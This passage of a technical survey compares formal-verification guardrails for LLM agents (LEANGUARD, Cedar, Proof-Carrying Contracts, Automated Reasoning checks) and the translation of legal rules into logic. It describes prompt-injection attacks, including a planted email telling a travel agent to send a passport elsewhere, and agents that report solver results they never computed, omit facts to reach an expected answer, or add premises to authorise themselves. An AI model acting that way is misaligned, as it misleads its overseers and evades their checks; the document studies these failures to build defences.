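| The customer confirmed this exact exchange | confirmation record | fails | holds |

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program computes these answers correctly, using a Lean library for linear temporal logic. The library's operators refer to later points in time, so they reversed the log to put the newest event first. Moving forward through the list then means going back in time, so ONCE becomes "eventually", PREVIOUS becomes "next", and SINCE becomes "until". They proved that for every formula and every possible log, the program returns "true" exactly when the reversed log satisfies the corresponding temporal formula.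 Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many possible logs. They then extended the proof to the whole decision, including the condition on errors.

### What LEANGUARD gives up

LEANGUARD's rules are only conditions on tool calls, so it avoids the paradoxes of deontic logic but also loses much of what deontic logics were designed to do.

In the example of the frozen account and the faulty item, a requirement would block the refund. The shop's duty to refund isn't in the policy, so LEANGUARD can't detect that two duties conflict or that the shop still owes the customer money. Exceptions also take more work to write, because a permit can't override a requirement and the author has to build every exception into the requirement itself.

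Rules can only partly express contrary-to-duty obligations. If the agent has paid money into a frozen account, a rule could deny all its other changes until it has reported the payment, and the operators for the past are enough to express this rule. But an agent that stopped working without reporting the payment would break no rule.

### Tests on customer service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They wrote the enforceable parts of the three company policies as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no guardrail, a guardrail that only reported that it had blocked a call, and a guardrail that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

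Without a guardrail, the agents made at least 33 calls that changed something and that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The true number may be higher because nobody could check afterwards whether the simulated customers had consented. With LEANGUARD there were none, which its design guarantees because it runs only the calls it allows. The tests are therefore more useful for measuring its drawbacks.

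The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guardrail, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with feedback. The difference between no guardrail and feedback could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). However, success in the shop fell from 73.9% to 66.0% with feedback, while it rose slightly in the other two domains. In a separate run with one model and four attempts per task, success in the shop also fell, from 86.9% to 75.0%. A rule stricter than the benchmark's own policy stopped 158 calls, which may explain part of the loss.

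The tests also give some evidence on whether the Lean rules match the written policies. A language model acting as judge found a breach of the written policy in 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 6.5% of guarded episodes with feedback. LEANGUARD had allowed every call that the judge flagged in the guarded episodes. Sankar and colleagues audited these cases and found that some were the judge's mistakes, because it had no access to the database. Others broke rules that the Lean policy leaves out, such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

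A few confirmation records were wrong, including one that omitted a limit the customer had put on the payment. The experiments had no real confirmation screen, so a language model produced the records from the conversation. The proof that the agent never acts without a confirmation record is still valid, but a record does not guarantee that the customer agreed.

Sankar and colleagues also compared LEANGUARD with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to judge each call, and Progent, which enforces rules about what each tool may do. Calls that broke the Lean policy took effect in 1.6% of episodes with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, against 2.0% with no guardrail. Neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison favours LEANGUARD because it measures compliance with LEANGUARD's own rules, which the other systems did not have.

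### Tests under attack

The second set of tests used 2,611 cases in seven domains from DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The attacks are either direct, where the attacker gives the agent harmful instructions, or indirect, where the instructions are in material the agent reads.

| Outcome | No guardrail | LEANGUARD with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack succeeds | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attack succeeds | 22.3% | 3.8% |
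| Agent completes a legitimate task | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In these tests the agents could read customer records and public data but not change anything. This prevents both fraudulent and legitimate bookings. In travel, finance and law, the agents completed no legitimate tasks. About half of the legitimate tasks lost were medical ones in which LEANGUARD blocked the agent from registering the patient. An ordinary read-only account would presumably have stopped most of the same attacks without Lean.

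In telecom, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. But legitimate telecom tasks rarely require the agent to change anything. The DTap tests include attackers but no permitted changes. τ²-bench does test permitted changes, but without attackers, so neither benchmark measures how well LEANGUARD would distinguish a customer's payment from an attacker's when the policy allows payments.

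In all 289 guarded episodes where an attack still succeeded, LEANGUARD had allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill or a manipulated diagnosis, which a guardrail on tool calls can't prevent.

### Repairing a blocked call

LEANGUARD includes a tool that looks for an acceptable version of a blocked call. It tries up to 32 changes to the call's arguments. For each change, it searches for a proof that the policy allows the new call and that the change meets a formal condition meant to preserve the user's intent. For example, if an account has 40 of its 100 units left and the agent proposes to spend 70, the tool can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

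Sankar and colleagues ran this tool on the logs of the τ²-bench tests. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were due to the values of the arguments, and the tool found a proved repair for 88 of them. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds and never more than 70. The agents did not receive the repairs, so nobody knows how much they would have helped.

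This is a small-scale example of proof search at each call. It suggests that the search can be fast when the facts are fixed and the rules involve only lookups and simple arithmetic, but it is not evidence about search speed in the richer logics of obligation, time and knowledge.

### Cedar: a verified model beside the production code

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing policies about who may do what to which data. Each policy permits or forbids an action under certain conditions. Cedar denies a request if no policy permits it or if any policy forbids it. Customers have been able to use Cedar to check agents' tool calls since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

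Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a compromise between proof and testing. They wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for instance, that a satisfied prohibition always overrides any permission and that the order of the policies never affects the decision. Customers use a separate program written in Rust. To check that the two agree, the developers run millions of random policies and requests through both. They decided against deploying the Lean version because Lean lacks many useful libraries and its compiled code is hard to debug.

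The proofs found four bugs, including an endless loop that tests would probably have missed. Testing found 21 more, some in parts that the Lean model doesn't cover. The theorems are about the model, so they apply to the production program only to the extent that testing has found all the differences between the two. LEANGUARD doesn't have this problem, because it runs the Lean code that the proofs are about.

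Cedar also handles errors differently, by ignoring any policy that causes one. Ignoring a permission is harmless, but ignoring a prohibition could let a forbidden action through. Cedar therefore includes a validator that checks policies in advance. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that the policies it accepts never cause type errors, such as comparing a date with a name, as long as requests have the declared form.

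AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example policy that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The policy takes that date from the arguments of the agent's own tool call, so an agent that gave a false date could pass the check unless the refund tool compared the date with the shop's records. LEANGUARD would take the date from the database. Cedar can also use the database's date if the host program supplies it as a trusted fact, but if a developer forgot to set this up, no theorem about Cedar would reveal the mistake.

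Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls. To enforce "the customer has confirmed since the last price change", the host program would have to check its logs to see whether this is true and pass the result to Cedar. The part of the rule that is easiest to get wrong would then be in unverified code.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol and its five microseconds

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, a guardrail for financial agents. Compliance officers write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available capital. An AI system named Aristotle translates the rules into Lean in advance. When an agent proposes a trade, the guardrail turns "this trade satisfies the rules" into a conjecture and allows the trade only if Lean proves it.

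Rashie puts the delay at about 5 microseconds per verification and concludes that formal verification is no longer a bottleneck. The paper offers a plan for building the system but no measurements of it. The 5-microsecond figure comes from AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, where it is the average time that Cedar's Lean model takes to evaluate one test input. In that test, Lean runs a compiled program and checks no proof. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling the models takes 185 seconds, according to the same article.

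The distinction matters because every trade produces a new statement with new numbers, and the agent has to wait while a tool finds a proof of it. Rashie expects a Lean tool called *grind* to find the proof in under a millisecond for simple arithmetic. That may be realistic, since LEANGUARD's repair search also uses *grind* and takes about 2 milliseconds. Alternatively, the developers could compile the rules into a program and prove the program correct in advance. The delay might then be a few microseconds, but the kernel would no longer check a proof for each trade.

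The protocol also labels an action "Refuted" whenever Lean fails to prove that it complies. Blocking the action is a sensible precaution, but a failed proof does not show that the action breaks the rule. The label could do harm because Rashie wants to translate failed proofs into the explanations that lenders must give rejected applicants. An applicant could receive a letter stating that they have too much debt for their income when the prover had only timed out. To avoid this, the guardrail would need to prove that the application breaks the rule before giving that reason.

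### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) has the agent find the proofs. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s technique in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety. In the paper's design, an agent can affect the outside world only through a program called the Airlock, which holds the passwords, documents and money. The agent sends a Lean proof with each call, and the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

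Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract has three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros.
- It books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- It sends the passport only to the consulate.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so there is no valid proof and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating, which comes out as 5. It then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books it for 900 euros. Later it reads an email with a planted instruction to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that call too. In both cases the statements that the agent would need to prove are false, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or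 the attack.

The statement for each call depends on three things. C(s) means that the contract's conditions hold in state s. View(s) is what the agent can see of that state. D(i, s, s′) is a model of the tool, and it means that a call with input i, starting in s, could lead to s′ at some point while it runs. If the agent currently sees v, it has to prove that

∀s. (View(s) = v ∧ C(s)) → [(∃s′. D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′. D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))],

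where s ranges over the states in which the contract is in force. In words, whatever the agent can't see, everything that the call could lead to must respect the contract. For the 900-euro booking, the agent has to show that the total stays within 2,000 euros and that the hotel's rating is high enough, whether the hotel accepts or declines.

The "∃" part requires the model to describe at least one outcome. Without it, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because "every outcome respects the contract" is trivially true when there are no outcomes. The same kind of gap produced the duty to kill Mary in the data-protection example.

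Proving takes time, and the facts may change meanwhile. Between calls, the Airlock therefore runs a control routine that takes new readings and can intervene if necessary. The agent chooses a number n and proves that its call will still be safe after up to n rounds of this routine. If the proof arrives after more than n rounds, the Airlock refuses the call. Suppose the budget must also cover a service that charges up to 10 euros per round, and the agent has already committed 1,000 euros. Ignoring charges during the booking itself, a proof for a 900-euro room can allow for at most 10 rounds. An agent with a slower prover must allow for more rounds, and so leave more of the budget unspent.

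Ciliberto and colleagues see two advantages over ordinary policies. First, nobody has to work out in advance which calls are safe. The parties state what must remain true and describe what the tools do, and this determines what must be proved for each call. They give the example of a self-driving car, where it is easy to say that the car must not crash but hard to write rules for steering and braking that prevent every crash without forbidding safe driving. Second, the contract can use conditions that no program can always decide, because the Airlock only has to check a proof for the case at hand.

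The travel contract doesn't require either advantage, because an ordinary policy engine could add up the costs, look up the rating and compare the address with a list. The case for the design therefore depends on harder contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time, which they leave to future work. That rate matters because an agent that can't find a proof can't do its job, even if the action is safe.

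The design deals with inaction better than LEANGUARD does. The Airlock holds a fee of 300 euros and releases it when the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the visa has been granted. If the agent hasn't proved both after 30 days, the Airlock refunds the family. This gives the agency a reason to finish the work, although no rule obliges the agent to take any particular step.

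However, because the agent writes the proofs, it could try to exploit kernel bugs like the two found in Lean. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using several independent checkers to reduce this risk. The rating is another weak point, because it comes from a language model that both parties choose when they sign. A valid proof shows only that the model gave the hotel an 8, which may be the result of a flattering description.

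### How long the steps take

These timings come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. Sankar and colleagues don't report how long LEANGUARD takes to make live decisions. The nearest comparison is *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), which also checks rules about the order of events on τ²-bench.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
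| Cedar's production program decides on a request | median 4 to 11 microseconds | Cutler and colleagues |
| Cedar's Lean model decides on a request | median 6 microseconds | Disselkoen and colleagues |
| A program checks 43 temporal contracts | median 0.6 ms, 99th percentile 1.4 ms | *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* |
| LEANGUARD searches for a repair | median 2 ms, at most 70 ms | Sankar and colleagues |
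| Lean checks a repair that the search has found | median 8 ms | Sankar and colleagues |
| Lean starts up and checks a file of up to 416 replayed decisions | 43 to 50 seconds | Sankar and colleagues |

The Cedar figures for the production program come from *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024). They exclude the time needed to fetch policies and data, so a guardrail that queries a database at each call would take longer.

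Checking a repair took longer than finding one. The usual rule that proofs are hard to find and easy to check applies to difficult problems, and these were easy. The last row shows a practical problem for designs that check a proof at each call. Loading Lean and its mathematical library took almost all of the 43 to 50 seconds. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that checks each proof by running Lean on a whole file, which repeats the start-up delay every time. A guardrail would need to keep Lean loaded or use a small library.

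A few milliseconds hardly matter for an agent built on a language model. Rashie estimates that asking a second language model to judge a call adds 500 milliseconds or more. Delay is therefore not a strong argument against any of the three designs when the rules are simple. It becomes one when the rules require substantial search, which none of these timings cover.

### What a proof assistant adds

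When LEANGUARD makes a decision, it evaluates rules on facts, as an ordinary policy engine does. If the engine has no bugs, proving it correct changes none of its decisions. The proof protects against bugs in the engine. Cedar's record suggests that such bugs are common enough to justify some protection, but also that testing finds many of them.

An SMT solver is most useful when developers write or change the rules. Cutler and colleagues translate Cedar policies into conditions that a solver can always decide, which lets them check, for instance, whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. Translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. In an example from AWS, one policy permits refunds below 100 dollars for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below 500 dollars for gold and platinum customers. The analysis detects that the permission can never take effect. Developers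 don't have to write a proof to use this analysis. The hardest proof about Cedar in Lean took 18 person-days, although language models have probably made such proofs much faster to write since then.

This kind of checking requires a restricted language. In Cedar, teams can belong to other teams, but no team may belong to itself. Stating that rule for all teams requires a quantifier, which would make the problem undecidable and cause timeouts. Cutler and colleagues therefore state it only for the teams and other items that the policy refers to, and they proved by hand that this is enough.

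Solvers also have trouble with histories of unlimited length. *MANTRA* (2026) uses the SMT solver Z3 to look for sequences of tool calls, up to a fixed number of steps, on which a set of compliance checks disagrees with a model of the tools. A proof assistant can use induction to cover every length, as in LEANGUARD's theorem about all possible logs. It can also establish facts about a particular policy. For the DTap policy, Sankar and colleagues proved that every allowed call has a valid authorisation for each of its effects and, where the policy requires one, an unused confirmation.

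The case for a proof assistant is therefore strongest when a policy engine can't evaluate a rule and a solver can't decide it, but somebody can still find a proof for the particular action. Proof-Carrying Contracts is aimed at such rules but has not yet been tested on them. For a shop's refund policy, a policy engine, with a solver to analyse the rules, would do most of what a proof assistant could do.

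None of these tools can check whether the rules and facts describe the real situation. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates the theorems that Lean has checked from the assumptions needed to apply them to a deployed system, such as the assumption that the monitor observes every relevant action. The rules can also contain errors. *Soteria* (2026) presents another guardrail with formally verified planning. Its developers took a few hours per benchmark to formalise the policies, and when they audited their results, they found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out.

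## Translating rules and facts into formal statements

Before a prover or a policy engine can apply a rule, someone has to turn it into a formula. Experts have mostly done this by hand, which is slow. An experienced coder manages four or five pages of law a day, according to anecdotal reports mentioned in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025). Researchers therefore increasingly use language models for autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements.

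Developers translate a guardrail's rules into formal statements once, before deployment. The facts of each case also need translating if they come from conversations or documents. LEANGUARD avoids this second translation by taking its evidence only from trusted records. No kernel can check either translation, because a kernel compares formulas with formulas, and the originals are not formulas.

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund a faulty item within a reasonable time, unless the customer damaged it. A developer might write "faulty or recent" where the policy means "faulty and recent", translate "a reasonable time" as five years, or forget the exception for damage. Any of these mistakes could let the agent pay a refund the shop never meant to allow, even with a valid proof that the formal rules permit it.

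### One clause, two verdicts

Horner and colleagues translated part of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which includes a clause about closing complaints. In simplified form, a phone company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. Here are two ways to write this in defeasible deontic logic, where "⇒" marks a rule that a stronger rule can defeat:

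| Rule | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| complaint, customer consents ⇒ closing is permitted | included | included |
| complaint, company has complied with the other clauses ⇒ closing is permitted | included | included |
| complaint ⇒ closing is forbidden | left out | included |

Suppose the company's agent wants to close a complaint although the customer has not consented and the company has not complied with the other clauses. A guardrail that blocks whatever is provably forbidden would stop the agent under version 2, but would let it close the complaint under version 1, where no rule forbids anything. Version 1 leaves out the word "only", though it looks complete because it mentions every condition in the clause.

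A guardrail that requires a proof of permission would block the closure under both versions. Under version 2, it would also block the closure when the customer consents, because the permission and the prohibition then both apply, neither outranks the other, and the logic derives neither. To fix this, the developer has to add that the permissions are stronger than the prohibition. Horner and colleagues left such rankings to future work because their material contained few of them.

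### What the telecommunications study measured

Horner and colleagues tested language models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 22 short passages about handling complaints. They gave the models step-by-step instructions and three worked examples, then scored the rules the models wrote. A passage lost half its score if the rules did not cover everything in it. They also checked each rule with five questions about its syntax, its meaning, the choice between obligation, permission and prohibition, its conditions, and the names of its terms. A rule that failed one question automatically failed the later ones.

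They also compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written for the same passages. The model o3 wrote 57 rules, of which 36 fully matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. Some other set-ups also reached 36 matches, but none exceeded it, so even the best left nearly a third of the expert rules without a full match. When GPT-4o received all the passages at once, it wrote 36 rules, of which 29 matched.

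The matching somewhat understates the models' accuracy. For example, the code requires a company to explain its priorities to customers who ask for urgent treatment. Some models wrote a rule for this, but the expert version left it out, so the correct rule counted as an error. The models are also out of date, and current ones would probably score higher.

In the comparison with the expert version, the models labelled every term correctly as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They did less well on conditions and vocabulary. Where the experts always used the term "resolvable15Days", models wrote "resolveIn15Days" in one passage and "resolvedBy15Days" in another. A prover treats these as unrelated even though they mean much the same thing, so a rule that concludes one of them never triggers a rule that needs the other. Similarly, the models gave the clause on closing complaints a condition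 meaning "the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but nothing in their translation of clause 8.2.1(c) could make that condition true, so the permission to close a complaint could never apply.

The experts' version may itself not be the right standard. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated parts of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules were identical, and only about 3% had the same meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, that share rose to between 26% and 53%. Only a court can give a binding interpretation, and only for provisions that somebody has disputed, so most rules have no official formula to compare a translation against.

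### Errors that passed four AI reviewers

*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) adds layers of review. For a given article of the GDPR, one AI agent writes a short story that ends in a yes-or-no legal question, a rule with conditions and exceptions, and a list of facts from the story. An ordinary program applies the rule to the facts and computes the answer. Four other agents then give scores from 0 to 100 for the story, the form of the rule, the logic and the law. The first agent revises its work until the average score exceeds 70.

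An average is a lenient test. A sample with three scores of 95 and a zero for its legal content would pass with 71.25.

In total, 400 samples passed. Six human annotators selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed the result. Nguyen and colleagues give no overall accuracy figure, and the 120 would not be representative of the 400 because they were chosen for clarity. Each annotator saw different samples, so the study can't show how much they would have agreed. The study is useful for the errors it describes, all of which the AI reviewers had missed.

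In one story, a steel company hires a medical provider to examine its machine operators. The GDPR allows the provider to process health data for occupational medicine. The company then asks for the workers' anxiety scores and medication records to use in its own staff planning. The formal rule treated all this data processing as one activity, so the provider's exception also covered the company, and the program concluded that the company could lawfully use the records. The rule needed a separate check for each organisation and purpose.

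In another story, a customer asks a fitness app to transfer her data to a competitor. The AI agent wrote a rule that counts the data as hers only if the app has verified her identity. Under the program, she therefore has no right to the transfer until verification is finished. She already has that right in law, and verification only affects when the app can safely carry out the request. A guardrail using this rule would give the wrong reason for a delay, and might reject a request that it should keep open.

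Sometimes the agent translated the rule correctly but listed the wrong facts. In one example, a company with a lawful consent form plans to tick the advertising box in advance and make consent harder to withdraw, and the question was whether the planned form would be lawful. The agent listed facts about the existing form, including that the box is not ticked by default, which point towards the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues also noticed agents manipulating the result. When the expected answer was "no", an agent could get it by listing no facts, because the program treats every missing fact as not established.

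### Vague terms and unstated assumptions

Some legal terms require a judgement that no list of conditions can replace. The GDPR lets companies process data for their "legitimate interests" unless the person's own rights and interests weigh more. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' stories, an online pharmacy wants to send advertising to a customer who did not tick the box for marketing emails. The AI agent listed it as a fact that her rights did not outweigh the pharmacy's interests. Because that was the whole question in dispute, there was nothing left to check with logic.

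A developer faces the same choice with "reasonable". Replacing "a reasonable time" with "30 days" makes the rule easy to check, but the developer has made up the number, and it will be wrong for some cases. Keeping "reasonable" as an undefined term preserves the wording, but a person or a language model must then decide in each case whether the time was reasonable.

Even precise texts leave out assumptions that readers supply without noticing. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this with real confidentiality agreements. In one example, an agreement allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer would probably conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When Wang and colleagues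 relabelled 400 examples by the standards of strict logic, 89 changed from clearly true or clearly false to undecided. Annotators agreed with one another on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion followed or still needed an assumption.

They then had five language models translate the examples into logic and passed the results to the SMT solver Z3. With the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver's answers matched the human labels 74.5% of the time. The other models scored between 42% and 60%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

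Claude scored higher, at 83.0%, when it gave the final answer itself. It was instructed to run the solver on its formulas, but models often reported an answer without doing so, and that answer sometimes contradicted what the solver would have returned. A guardrail therefore has to run the solver itself rather than rely on the model's answer, despite the higher score. A developer who wants the missing assumptions included has to write them down.

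### The bioethics experiment

Farjami and colleagues, whose system translates arguments into Isabelle, tested how much the choice of logic matters. They wrote or adapted 103 problems. Of these, 47 concern bioethics, and the rest involve classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and notions such as necessity and obligation. Each problem has premises, a conclusion, and an explanation that is supposed to lead from one to the other. A language model translates all three. If Isabelle can't prove the conclusion, the system sends the model the failed step, and the model revises the explanation, up to three times.

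The experiment compared ordinary first-order logic with three deontic logics. "Proved" is the share of problems that ended with a valid proof, and the times are averages over those problems only.

| Logic | Proved: GPT-4o | Proved: DeepSeek | Syntax errors: GPT-4o | Syntax errors: DeepSeek | Time: GPT-4o | Time: DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.81% | 42.72% | 2.9% | 3.9% | 104 s | 109 s |
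| Standard deontic logic (KD) | 77.67% | 76.70% | 1.9% | 7.8% | 59 s | 65 s |
| System E | 51.46% | 60.19% | 12.6% | 16.5% | 65 s | 69 s |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.76% | 61.17% | 5.8% | 19.4% | 50 s | 60 s |

First-order logic has no operator for obligation, so the model had to add a premise even for the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Its first-order formalizations had few syntax errors but also yielded few proofs. GPT-4o succeeded on 13% of the bioethical problems in first-order logic, 77% in standard deontic logic and 83% in the Carmo and Jones logic. But first-order logic did best on the ten common-sense problems.

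The experiment used GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the percentages are a poor guide to what is possible now. The differences between the logics may also have shrunk, especially for syntax errors, which mostly reflect a model's familiarity with an unusual notation. The solving times would be too long for a guardrail that runs while a customer waits, but not for checking rules in advance.

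A system can also score high here without good judgement. Standard deontic logic scored highest, even though in that logic one unlawful use of data leads to a duty to kill Mary. Every explanation in the problems is supposed to support its conclusion, so the system never has to reject a bad argument. A system that added each conclusion to its own premises would score close to 100%, as long as the premises remained consistent.

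### Repairing an argument until it proves

In one problem that illustrates the effect of a repair, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. The premises are that one should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the benefit is a reason to treat the patient, and the refusal would normally be a reason not to. But a confused patient's refusal is not an autonomous decision, so only the reason to treat remains.

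This doesn't yet prove the conclusion, because someone can have a reason to do something, and no reason against it, without being obliged to do it. For example, many acts that promote other people's wellbeing are good but not obligatory.

In the Carmo and Jones logic, GPT-4o filled the gap by adding a sentence stating that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing by giving life-saving treatment takes precedence. This makes promoting wellbeing an obligation, whereas the original premise described it as good. The formal version reads "given that the refusal is not autonomous, one ought to treat". Since the patient's refusal was not autonomous, the conclusion follows in one step by factual detachment. The other three logics produced no valid proof of this case. With first-order logic and system E, the model's first repair added conditions on when a refusal counts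 as a reason, but still did not justify the step from reasons to duty.

The repair therefore added the missing premise, so Isabelle checked a different argument from the original. A doctor could accept everything in the original and still reject the added premise, for example because there is time to wait for the fever to fall, or because a relative has the authority to decide. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether the repairs were the most natural ones.

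This kind of repair is useful if somebody reviews the result. The failed proof revealed a real gap, and a hospital's ethics committee could decide whether to adopt the new premise. The same repair is dangerous in a guardrail if the agent's own model can add premises until the action becomes permissible, because the agent could then authorise its own actions. The rules should stay fixed while the agent runs, and the people responsible for the rules should review any new premise.

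Later models have the same problem. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash translate everyday inferences into Isabelle and revise each translation up to five times, with GPT-5.4-mini checking its meaning. Isabelle accepted 99.7% of the translations, but only 63.3% were also faithful to the original text, according to an AI judge. The gap was smaller for mathematical statements in Lean, with 91.4% accepted and 75.6% faithful. The 63.3% figure is rough because the judge agreed with human annotators on only about 70% of everyday inferences.

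In a sample that people checked by hand, revision corrected 16% of the everyday inferences and introduced errors into 8% that had been correct. These errors arose when a checker wrongly rejected a good translation and the model changed it in response. In one case, the model added an unstated premise that someone in the text was human, and the checker for meaning did not flag it. The premise was probably true, which makes such errors hard to notice.

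### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon already sells a system of this kind. Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service, compare a chatbot's answers with a formal version of a company's policy. They use SMT solvers, not a proof assistant. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* suggests using them in areas such as mortgage approvals, insurance and employee benefits.

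A customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters, and language models extract variables and if-then rules from it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. Suppose an employee tells the chatbot they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that they are eligible. Several language models independently translate the exchange into "full-time = true", "months = 18" and the claim "eligible = true". The solver then proves the claim from the rule and the two facts, and returns "valid".

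If the rules contradict the claim, the result is "invalid". If they neither prove nor contradict it, the result is "satisfiable" and includes one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. There are other results for contradictory premises, translations that disagree too much, and problems that are too complex.

The parental leave rule has the same weakness as version 1 of the complaints clause. Suppose an employee with six months of service asks, and the chatbot again answers "yes". Most people would read the policy as excluding this employee. But the formal rule defines only who is eligible, not who isn't, so the solver can't refute the answer and returns "satisfiable". An application that blocks only "invalid" answers would let this answer through. To prevent this, the customer needs a second rule that makes everyone else ineligible.

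The translation depends heavily on the descriptions of the variables. If a description reads only "how long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "two years" into 24 months. AWS recommends spelling out units, synonyms and special cases. The confidence score is the share of models that agree on a translation, and the customer sets the minimum score. A higher minimum gives fewer but more reliable results.

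The solver can check only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the system may mark the claim as valid. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, but the application has to check that list.

Automated Reasoning checks are also weaker than a guardrail on an agent's actions. They return findings but don't block anything, so the customer's application has to act on the findings. They treat any premise in the text as true, so an employee who falsely claims 18 months of service gets a "valid" answer. AWS advises using a separate filter against planted instructions.

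AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". This figure is a best case, and it covers only correct answers, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers also pass. A company would have to measure how often the checks recognize correct answers and how often they pass wrong ones on its own policy.

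### Ways to check a translation

No single test can establish that a formula means the same thing as the text, so developers combine several imperfect ones. Version 1 of the complaints clause, which omits the prohibition, is useful for comparing these tests.

**Back-translation** turns the formula back into ordinary language so that somebody can compare the result with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates the comparison. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic once more, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The paper tests this on 227 rules from Texas law about traffic, hunting and fishing, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law.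 When each model diagnosed and repaired its own errors, the share rose to between 79% and 86%. It reached 91% for traffic and 95% for hunting and fishing when Claude diagnosed the errors and GPT-5.2 did the rest.

Equivalence is evidence of a good translation but doesn't guarantee one. A separate language model, which also makes mistakes, compared the English versions and flagged about 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence check as having changed meaning, against 29% of those that failed. Rules with exceptions were among the hardest to repair, because the English version could restate an exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. Conditional limits were also difficult because the models tended to drop the condition.

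If the first translation omits something, the English version will omit it too, and the two formulas will match. Version 1 would become "the company may close a complaint if the customer consents", which translates back into version 1. A person reading the English might also miss the omission, because people often say "if" when they mean "only if".

**Test cases** would catch this error easily. A tester describes a customer who has not consented, expects a prohibition, and finds that version 1 doesn't produce one. But somebody has to think of the case and know the right answer. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations, and the difficult cases are those where rules interact. AWS generates test scenarios automatically from a policy's definitions, which helps people find surprising consequences. But a scenario built from the formal rules can contain only things the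 rules have terms for, so it would never include the fake doctor's note. Somebody who has read only the original policy is more likely to think of it.

Comparing **independent translations** reveals ambiguity. If one model includes the prohibition and another leaves it out, a solver can show that they differ on the customer who has not consented, and a person can decide which is right. This works only if the translations share a vocabulary, which is why Amrollahi and colleagues gave their models a fixed list of nearly 200 terms for each area of law. The method fails when every translator makes the same mistake, as language models with similar training may well do. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because even experts rarely write equivalent rules. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes methods that test whether a translation is equivalent to a trusted reference, but a company formalising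 its own policy for the first time has no such reference.

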